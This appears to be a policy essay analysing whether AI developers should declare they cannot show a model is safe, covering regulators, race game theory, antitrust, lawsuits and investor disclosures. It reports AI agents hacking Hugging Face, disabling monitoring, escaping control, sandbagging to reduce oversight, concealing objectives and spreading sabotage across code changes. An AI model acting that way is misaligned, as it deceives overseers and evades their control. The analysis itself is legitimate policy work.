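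Officials needn't wait for a declaration to ask for evidence, because asking takes little effort. In August House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions about its recent hacking incidents and gave it two weeks to answer. One question, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026), was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. Democrats were in the minority then, but from January they will control the committees and can issue subpoenas.

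Regulators could write better questions only if the declaration named the step that fails and the evidence the company looked for. They could then ask, for example, for the results of every test in which a model tried to spread sabotage across small code changes. Without those details, they might ask for everything on safety and receive 50,000 pages.

Officials could also put the same question to the other developers. The New York City Council did something similar in October, when its speaker, Julie Menin, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to put a number on the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied, "I don't know", and said that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

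But Dwyer also said that companies should not train a model without "an extremely strong case" that they can keep it under human control, which is very close to the affirmative case. A good follow-up question would have been whether OpenAI had such a case for its most capable internal model, and who outside the company had read it. Dwyer could reasonably say that nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, but could much less easily claim not to know whether the company has written the case. To put the same question to competitors, a regulator needs a declaration to give the exact standard and say which model and uses it covers. Otherwise each competitor can answer a slightly different and easier question.

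Research funding probably also makes sense at 30%. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed $100 million a year for federal research and evaluation in AI security. A declaration would mainly help an agency decide how to spend the money. If a company said it could make its case if it had a reliable way to expose hidden goals, the agency could plant such goals in test models and pay several independent teams to find them. If the company said only that it needed four more months, public money might add little.

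Conditions on use are more expensive and easier to get wrong. A government could require people to approve every change a model makes to the code that trains its successor, or bar the model from that work. A company's declaration that it cannot rule out sabotage of its training code would support either rule, but not a ban on using the same model for translation. The regulator would therefore need to know which uses the failed argument covers and what the company already plans to do about them.

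In the United States, the regulator would also need the legal power to act. The agreement President Trump signed with AI companies in September consists of voluntary steps. The White House called the pledge "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

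Any such condition needs a way to end. If the company states in its declaration what evidence would change its verdict, the regulator can have outside experts check whether that evidence would be good enough, and then write it into the order. Otherwise, the regulator has to choose an expiry date with no scientific basis or leave the restriction in place until the company's lobbyists get it removed.

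## What rival developers can infer and how they may respond

Competitors would read a declaration with more technical knowledge than most officials have, and with more to gain or lose from their next move. Suppose OpenAI announced that it could not rule out sabotage by its newest model because it no longer trusted its monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind would learn three things:

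- A known method of showing that a model is aligned has failed.
- OpenAI has a model above the capability threshold.
- OpenAI may slow down.

News that the method failed gives rivals a reason to be cautious. If OpenAI named the step that failed, and Google DeepMind relied on similar monitoring, DeepMind could look for the same weakness in its own safety argument. If the announcement were vague, DeepMind could dismiss the failure as carelessness by OpenAI. A less scrupulous company might even take the news as permission to stop trying. When Anthropic loosened its policy in February, Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

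News of the model may speed up the race. A research director who hears that a competitor's model does most of that company's research will probably ask for more computing power. But competitors often know roughly how advanced each other's models are. Anthropic disclosed in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. Twelve days later, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published internal measurements of how fast the company's models were improving. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer idea of OpenAI's progress, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. A company that has already disclosed this much reveals little more to competitors by admitting that its safety argument fails.

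When competitors learn that a developer may pause, cautious ones could slow down too without falling behind it, and ambitious ones could try to take the lead.

### A game with two companies

A simple game with invented payoffs shows when pausing is the better choice. Two companies each choose whether to pause or continue. Both believe the chance of a catastrophe is *r* if they both continue, and each counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100. If only one continues, the chance falls to 0.6*r*. The company that paused still bears the risk, so each loses 60*r* on average. A company that considers a catastrophe half as bad behaves as if *r* were half as large.

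The table gives one company's payoffs.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | −60*r* |
| Company continues | 8 − 60*r* | 5 − 100*r* |

If the rival pauses, the company should pause too when 4 is more than 8 − 60*r*, which means *r* is above 4/60, or about 0.067. If the rival continues, the company should pause when −60*r* is more than 5 − 100*r*, which means *r* is above 5/40, or 0.125.

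Each company therefore does better to continue below 0.067 and to pause above 0.125, whatever the other does. Between those values, each does best to match the other, so they could settle into a joint pause or a joint race.

Both companies would prefer a joint pause to a joint race when *r* exceeds 0.01, because 4 then exceeds 5 − 100*r*. When *r* is between 0.01 and 0.067, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by continuing but both would be better off if both paused. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the same term for the real companies' situation in July.

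With these payoffs, a declaration changes the rival's strategy only if it moves the rival's *r* across one of the two thresholds. A rise from 0.02 to 0.06 triples the rival's estimate of the danger, but the rival still continues. A much smaller rise, from 0.06 to 0.07, makes it willing to match a pause.

Suppose the rival thinks *r* is 0.10 if nobody can show that a leading model is aligned, and 0.01 if somebody can. If a declaration raised the rival's confidence that nobody can from 30% to 77%, as in the regulator's example, *r* would rise from 0.037 to about 0.079, which is above the lower line. If the declaration looked like publicity, *r* would rise only to about 0.045, and the rival would carry on.

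Even at 0.079, the rival will pause only if it expects company. If it thinks the other company will pause with probability *q*, comparing the average payoffs shows that it should pause when

*r* > (5 − *q*) / (40 + 20*q*)

This gives 0.125 when the rival is sure the other company will continue, 0.09 when it thinks the chances are even, and 0.067 when it is sure the other company will pause. A rival at 0.079 needs to be about 71% confident of the other company's pause before it will pause too. If the declaring company says it will carry on as before, news of the failed method will not be enough to make that rival pause. A joint pause is harder to achieve with more companies. If each of four competitors has an independent 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all four do is only about 66%.

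The news about the model could also cancel the effect. If the rival learns that the technology is more powerful than it thought, it may value being the only company to continue at 10 instead of 8. The lower line then rises from 0.067 to 0.10, so a rival at 0.079 continues even if it is certain that the other company will pause.

### What models of technology races say about information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied how such news affects a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

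In a model of an AI race, a team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. The danger was lowest when teams knew nobody's capability, not even their own, higher when each team knew only its own, and highest when each knew everyone's. More teams or more enmity could also increase the danger.

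Suppose all developers have full information, and the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety level *s*. The runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning this way is worth about *s* − *d* to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between them. The runner-up will therefore overtake whenever *s* is above *d*/*e*, so the leader must keep its safety level no higher than that to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead is only 0.1, the chance is 80%.

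In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relaxed the assumption that the team in front always wins. In their model, being ahead makes winning more likely, and a race is more "decisive" if a small lead makes winning much more likely. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that learning about each other's capabilities gives competitors less reason to cut corners if they are far apart, but more reason if they are close. The harmful effect dominates when the race is highly decisive.

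The leading companies have some reason to think their race is decisive. In his September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that he strongly expected progress could continue until AI systems were improving themselves. A company that believes a lead of a few months could become permanent will react badly to learning that a competitor is just as advanced.

But in both models, the uncertainty is about who is ahead. The teams already know how much danger they create by doing less safety work. So the models cover news that a competitor has a powerful AI system, but not news that a method of making such systems safe has failed. They give a developer good reason to keep test scores out of its declaration, but we can't use them to determine whether the declaration as a whole would make the race more dangerous.

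### Would competitors treat a pause as an opportunity?

Karnofsky wrote in February that some companies not far behind the frontier, which he did not name, would see a competitor's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". In the game, these are companies with a low *r*. With an *r* of 0.03, a company gets 2 if both continue and 6.2 if its rival stops, so it benefits greatly from its rival's pause.

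Karnofsky also denied that the situation at the time was a prisoner's dilemma. A company in second place may have little interest in a joint pause, since it would stay there. If it values a joint pause at 2 instead of 4, it will not match a rival's pause until *r* reaches 0.10.

He acknowledged that this could change, and the leading companies now talk differently. Anthropic published an essay on self-improving AI a few months later. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Felstead (2026) in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Amodei called for the industry to pace itself. The heads of OpenAI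 and SpaceX's AI division and the co-founder of Google DeepMind agreed the same day, according to The Indian Express in *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*.

Executives would say these things if their companies were between the two lines of the game, where each company will stop if the others do. But a company below the lower line could say them too if it thought nobody would accept the offer to stop.

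The developers' actions are less encouraging. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused one kind of training and its work on the next Astra model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic states in its share prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Lawyers write prospectuses cautiously, but a competitor deciding whether to pause should still take that statement into account.

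Companies further behind the leaders have shown less interest. The French developer Mistral accused some incumbents of using the moment to consolidate their position. Axios reported that American companies and officials also fear China would take the lead if they slowed down alone. Karnofsky's claim is therefore probably still true of some companies, though it fits the leaders less well than it did in February.

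A declaration would do the most good if it came from a company with a clear lead over any competitor that would exploit a pause. Karnofsky makes the related point that the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw. A company that has fallen behind might make the same declaration just as sincerely, but its competitors would suspect that it wanted time to catch up.

### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

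Anthropic's policy includes some responses to competitors. Appendix A of version 3.4 describes three situations, two of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | What a competitor's declaration would do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead | Usually suggest that Anthropic has no such lead |
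| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor which has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can | Show that the condition does not hold |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Help only if the competitor also describes a better protection |

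Oddly, the second commitment could free a developer from having to delay just as it learns that the problem is harder than people thought. Suppose OpenAI and Google could both make strong arguments for their highly capable models and Anthropic could not. Anthropic would have to delay. If Google then discovered a mistake in its argument and declared that it could not make a strong one, Anthropic would no longer have to delay. If all three companies had adopted the same commitment, Google's honest declaration would release the other two from it.

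Google might avoid this by locking its model away, since it could then perhaps argue that the model's risk was contained. A pause could even trigger the first commitment. If every close competitor publicly stopped short of the threshold and Anthropic had clear evidence that they would stay below it, Anthropic would have to make the strong argument itself or delay.

The third commitment is the easiest to trigger. If a company announced that it had stopped using its model to work on the code that trains the model's successor, and explained how it had done so cheaply, Anthropic would have to try to match that. But Anthropic would be responding to the new protection, which the company could have announced without declaring that the standard cannot be met.

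If Anthropic made the declaration itself, it would have to delay only if one of the first two situations applied. Otherwise, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Karnofsky says he sees these commitments more as a signal of intentions than as a solution to the coordination problem, and thinks their benefits and drawbacks are both small.

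### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki's November proposal would bind every developer that joined. It uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each fragment of text that came next, so a lower number means better prediction. If a model always gave the correct fragment a probability of 50%, its log-perplexity would be about 0.69.

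*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70, and the main ways of auditing alignment to get worse. He proposes limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitoring of written reasoning. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it would apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

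A declaration would not trigger such a limit, because admitting that a safety argument fails doesn't change a model's perplexity. But it could help the companies choose the limit. If a developer declared that it could not meet the standard for a model with a log-perplexity of 0.72, the industry could stop at that level until somebody fixed the safety argument. The declaration would also be evidence that the industry had not reached the milestone, especially if the developer said that no known method would work.

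In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find a way soon. A company that agrees to a limit might therefore be agreeing to stop for many years, which makes the proposal harder to accept.

Perplexity also misses many gains in capability. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all the progress came from training after the stage that perplexity measures, so a limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of it.

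Companies also split text into fragments differently. If one company's system produced 30% more fragments from the same text, a model that predicted the whole text equally well would score 0.62 instead of 0.80. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring performance per byte of text to avoid this.

Suleyman's response is also limited evidence of how competitors react to a disclosure that could hurt the company making it. Microsoft supported OpenAI's initiative and published a comparable score of 0.819 for its own model, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic had not followed, though it was in the quiet period after its share offering, when securities law makes such disclosures risky. Microsoft had special access to OpenAI's test data and was well behind OpenAI's newest models, so it had less to lose than Anthropic or Google would. Its willingness to publish a score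 is also weak evidence that a rival would stop work, which is much harder.

### What competition law allows

Competition law treats a company that pauses alone differently from companies that agree to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause might look like such an agreement. Even if a court did consider the reasons, it might reject safety as a justification, as the Supreme Court did when an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding.

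Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. A declaration of inability could also trigger these pauses. Felstead thinks the scheme raises little legal concern if each company decides for itself, more if each contracts separately with the same auditor, and much more if they sign a formal agreement. Commitments, notification and checks would make the pause work, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

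A declaration could create antitrust risk by itself if it included an offer to rivals. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, over an earnings call in which the company had set out terms for ending a price war with its only rival. A developer that says "we are pausing because we cannot make our case" faces less legal risk than one that says "we will pause for six months if Google does".

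On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division over an alleged agreement to slow down. The Indian Express reports that the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down alone. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) cites as a precedent the EU's fines on carmakers that agreed to limit emissions technology.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials have not been keen. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work and offered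 to meet any company with a specific concern.

A 2014 government statement on cybersecurity reassures companies that share technical information about threats. Mondaq calls it a useful model for AI safety, but notes that it doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or release timing. Developers could probably use similar guidance to share details of a failed safety test, but they would still have no safe way to promise each other a pause, which is the assurance they need between the two lines of the game.

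Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that stop to obey a law are not conspiring with each other. The law would also give each company a better reason to believe the others would stop.

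## Why a developer would rather not make the declaration

In February 2026, Karnofsky said that Anthropic's policy had made it harder for the company to judge its models fairly. Staff knew that declaring a model to be over one of the higher capability thresholds could do the company enormous damage, because the policy then implied a pause. Karnofsky also thought the pause would do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track.

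Karnofsky isn't a neutral witness. He led the rewrite that removed the implied pause and cites the pressure as a reason for it, and he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. His account is still plausible, because insiders rarely volunteer that their company was under pressure when it judged safety, and it would be strange if a decision that could halt a business of this size had caused no pressure.

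### How pressure bends a judgement

Pressure like this can change a verdict without anyone lying, starting with how people interpret the threshold. Anthropic's old AI R&D-4 threshold depended on whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It is unclear whether a model meets that threshold if it does 95% of the work but a colleague has to rescue it once a week. People who would have to stop their company if they answered yes will tend to focus on the other 5%.

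Pressure also affects which test results a team accepts. The team checks an alarmingly high score for leaked questions and faulty grading, but accepts a low score with relief, even though it may be wrong. Kumari reports that Anthropic has said a model could deliberately underperform to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces. The company would also benefit from a falsely low score.

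Finally, someone has to decide when an argument is good enough. Suppose a review panel would approve a safety team's weak argument 20% of the time, depending on who is in the room and what they notice. If the team submits the argument five times, rewriting it without really improving it, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and people at the company will remember the rewriting as diligence.

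Small choices also compound. Suppose a risk estimate depends on five judgement calls, and on each one the team picks a defensible answer that lowers the estimate by a factor of 1.5 compared with a neutral answer. The final estimate is then too low by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, even though a reviewer would find nothing outrageous in any one of the five calls.

Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. Mowshowitz is more doubtful. He writes that some requirements changed when they became inconvenient, and that for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic seemed to rely mostly on whether it found its own arguments reasonable. METR's objections to the February survey, in which Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no", are consistent with either view. The error was small and favored Anthropic, but small errors sometimes do that by chance.

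Mowshowitz reports that one of the harshest critics, the LessWrong commenter aysja, argued that a company has a deeper problem than its pause clause if it does not trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%. That price could mean either that traders thought the models were safe enough or that they expected Anthropic to always change the policy before it forced a pause.

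### Why Anthropic removed the implied pause

Karnofsky started pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it came out. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. People generally understood the policy to require Anthropic to protect its model weights against state-backed hackers by then. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

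He thought such a pause would be a mistake for one company acting alone. He also thought the old policy made one nearly unavoidable unless the company concluded that its models were still below the line. That gave the company a reason to reach that conclusion, which could easily distort its assessment.

The new policy separates three jobs that the old one combined. It recommends what the whole industry should do, sets goals for Anthropic in a separate roadmap, and has the company assess its models in Risk Reports. Under the old policy, a safety report was meant to show that Anthropic had met a standard. A Risk Report can in principle report any level of risk, and Karnofsky expected people to find it easier to be honest when a bad conclusion did not automatically stop the company.

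Karnofsky defends Anthropic's choice not to wait and see whether it ever needed the change. He says the old policy was distorting work every day, and that a change at the last possible moment, which he thought might come soon, would have looked much worse to competitors.

There is a little evidence that the change worked as he hoped. In November 2026 Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for automated research, which no longer triggered an automatic pause. But the threshold had a new definition and the models had improved a great deal, so Anthropic might have had to say the same under the old policy. It also made the statement in a securities filing, where omitting information can cost a company money.

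Removing the pause eliminated only the penalty that Anthropic had imposed on itself. Courts, investors, customers and politicians can still penalize a developer for making a declaration, and the developer might also fall behind its rivals.

### What plaintiffs can do with an admission

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to stop each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). They argue that the companies are breaking California's law against unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance.

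Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the defendants. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nonprofits cite Amodei and Elon Musk on AI's potential to destroy civilisation. They also cite a 10 November filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic's lawyers presumably included that warning to protect the company, but the nonprofits were using it against Anthropic two days later.

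In American courts, a plaintiff can generally use a defendant's own statements against it, despite the usual rule against hearsay. A chief executive's remark that AI might end civilisation is weak evidence about any particular product. A declaration of inability would be much more useful to a plaintiff, because it would show that on a certain date the company knew it could not rule out sabotage by a particular model. Without the declaration, the plaintiff might spend years obtaining internal emails and paying experts to establish the same thing.

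Under California's evidence rules, if a company fixes a fault after an accident, a plaintiff generally can't use the repair to prove negligence, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. But no such rule protects a company that publishes an account of the fault before the accident.

Four days after the nonprofits sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also cited nearly a decade of the company's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks.

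OpenAI had also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta then publicly described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that these were cases OpenAI had reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, but most people who heard the number probably missed the distinction. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also used both OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

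A lawyer reading this would probably advise other companies to publish less. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety and failing to answer detailed questions, so saying less is also risky. OpenAI replies that it has been transparent and that the state is singling it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. The court has not yet ruled on any of this.

The fines may be the smallest part of the cost. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would owe a total of $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If it counted one violation for each of a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

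Eight states sued OpenAI in October, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. According to Hindustan Times, they also want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. If a court granted that order, declaring that such a model could not meet an alignment standard would come close to admitting that OpenAI had to stop developing it.

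### What Anthropic tells investors

Securities law seems, at first sight, to give a developer a reason to make the declaration. A company selling shares to the American public can be liable if its registration statement is materially misleading, through either what it says or what it omits, so it has good reason to list everything that could go wrong. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its October 2026 filing to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

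Some of the warnings sound close to a declaration of inability. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic writes that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Business Today's *'Resist shutdown, conceal info'* quotes a stronger sentence from a draft, about tests that models may recognise. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic describes its release decisions as judgement calls.

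The table sets these statements beside what Anthropic argued in its August Risk Report.

| Subject | What Anthropic tells investors | What Anthropic argues in its Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviour | Models are getting better at concealing objectives, so measuring alignment may become harder | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Evaluation awareness | It creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (draft) | It may be more common than Anthropic believes |
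| Use inside the company | Misaligned models could undermine safety research and the training of future models | Safeguards would probably limit catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment |
| Safeguards | Anthropic can't guarantee that they will be adequate | They are "somewhat likely" to limit catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment |
| Overall | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | The risk from misalignment in the models covered is low |

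The two columns are consistent. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, a company can truthfully tell investors that it could happen and tell the public that the risk is low. But neither statement shows whether the argument for safety meets the standard, which a declaration would settle. Investors get a long list of possibilities without probabilities, while readers of the Risk Report get a rating, with the possibilities listed as limitations.

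Nolan calls the filing perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Both can be right, because Nolan is comparing the filing with other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz is comparing it with the seriousness of the danger. The filing's phrase "could pose" looks rather mild compared with Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

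Vague warnings to investors would protect Anthropic less if it reached a definite conclusion. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue a claim that Alphabet had misled them by describing security problems as merely possible after it had found one in its Google+ network. Similarly, if Anthropic's staff formally concluded that they could no longer make the argument about misalignment, it would be risky for the company to keep telling investors that measurement "may" get harder. A company that has reached such a conclusion therefore has a reason to disclose it, but the same risk gives a company a reason to avoid reaching one, which its staff can do by continuing to call the analysis unfinished.

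A developer has a strong financial incentive to avoid the declaration. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's IPO filing as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. If Anthropic declared that it could not rule out sabotage by the models doing this work, investors would have to doubt the plan. Before the share sale, people expected the company to be worth more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If a declaration cut a $1 trillion valuation by 5%, shareholders would lose $50 billion. The maximum fine under SB 53 for misleading statements about catastrophic risk is $1 million per violation.

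### Customers, staff and politicians

If a developer announced that it could not rule out its model spreading sabotage across small code changes, a bank's regulator might ask why the bank was still using that model to maintain its payment software. A competing model might be no safer, but its developer would have made no such announcement to prompt the question.

Large customers can leave quickly. By mid-June 2026 the Department of War said it had shifted at least two-thirds of its AI workflows away from Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). The dispute was about Anthropic's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so it is weak evidence of how customers would react to a safety admission. But Anthropic warned investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, and a declaration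 could easily have the same effect.

In that dispute, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. A company considering an unwelcome announcement would have to assume that it might face a similar dispute, and that winning in one court might not end it.

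A declaration might also convince some officials that the developer was lying and others that they should close it. After the industry's warnings in the autumn, Trump called the concerns "a hoax". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called them a "distraction" and said that if the developers could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports both reactions.

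Employees have their own reasons to dread the announcement. Many hold shares and would lose money if the price fell. Others joined because they believed the company would stop if it could not make its models safe. Mowshowitz says people made major life decisions based on what they understood Anthropic to have promised. If the company declared that it could not meet the standard and carried on, those people would have to decide whether they still wanted to work there. They can put off that decision as long as the company says the risk is low.

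### Why silence does not give a company away

Economists have a well-known argument that none of this should matter, because silence should do as much damage as an admission. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose the quality of developers' safety arguments is spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 100. Each developer can publish its true score or stay silent, but it can't fake a score. If everyone stays silent, outsiders assume each score is 50, the average, so every developer above 50 does better by publishing. Those still silent then average 25, so everyone above 25 publishes, and then everyone above 12.5. This continues until only the very worst have nothing to gain by publishing, and outsiders treat silence as proof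 of a terrible score.

This result depends on assumptions that do not hold for AI. If they did, developers with strong arguments would publish them, and everyone else's silence would amount to an admission of inability, so nobody would need to declare it.

Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), added a cost of publishing. If publishing costs a developer *c* points, the developer that is just indifferent has a score *t* for which publishing and silence are worth the same:

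*t* − *c* = *t*/2

The right-hand side is the average score of the silent developers. Their scores are spread evenly between 0 and *t*, so the average is *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*. If publishing is equivalent to losing 10 points, every developer who scores below 20 stays silent. If it is equivalent to losing 30, everyone below 60 does, including some with fairly respectable arguments.

Even a company with nothing to admit has reasons not to publish a good argument about misalignment. Writing one takes months of work by people who could be improving the model. Publishing it shows competitors how the company trains and monitors the model, and may help an attacker. Lawyers will also point out that a published claim of safety could support a deception suit if it turns out to be wrong. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer that publishes nothing has a weak argument or is just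 following cautious legal advice.

Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), considered outsiders who do not know whether the company has the information at all. Suppose publishing is free, but a developer has assessed its argument only with probability *p*. The silent group then contains developers that don't know their score, who average 50, and developers that know their score is below *t*, who average *t*/2. Silence is worth the average of the whole group:

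*t* = [50(1 − *p*) + *p*(*t*/100)(*t*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *p*(*t*/100)]

If outsiders are 90% sure that a developer has done the assessment, *t* is about 24. If they are only 50% sure, *t* rises to about 41. A developer with a score of 30 would therefore publish it in the first case. In the second, it would withhold the score, and outsiders couldn't tell it from a developer that hadn't done the assessment.

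Most developers have never promised to assess by a certain date their argument that they meet the standard, so outsiders can't say that the answer is overdue. When the evidence is ambiguous, a company may honestly not know how good its argument is. It can also choose not to find out, for example by never asking a sceptical team to attack the argument. Anthropic, by contrast, has committed to a Risk Report every three to six months, so people would wonder why if one failed to appear.

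The model's most unrealistic assumption is probably that nobody can fake a score. "Low risk" has no agreed definition, so a developer with a weak argument can publish it and call it adequate instead of staying silent. An outsider may need weeks and confidential data to show otherwise.

In the original model, a company publishes even a bad score, because outsiders would otherwise assume something worse. In Verrecchia's and Dye's versions, a company with a score below *t* stays silent, because it would lose more by publishing. Those versions fit AI better, so a developer with a weak argument probably makes a declaration only if a rule requires it, if it expects a bigger penalty later if it stays silent, or if the people in charge care about something other than the company's value.

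### What happened to companies that admitted weak accounting controls

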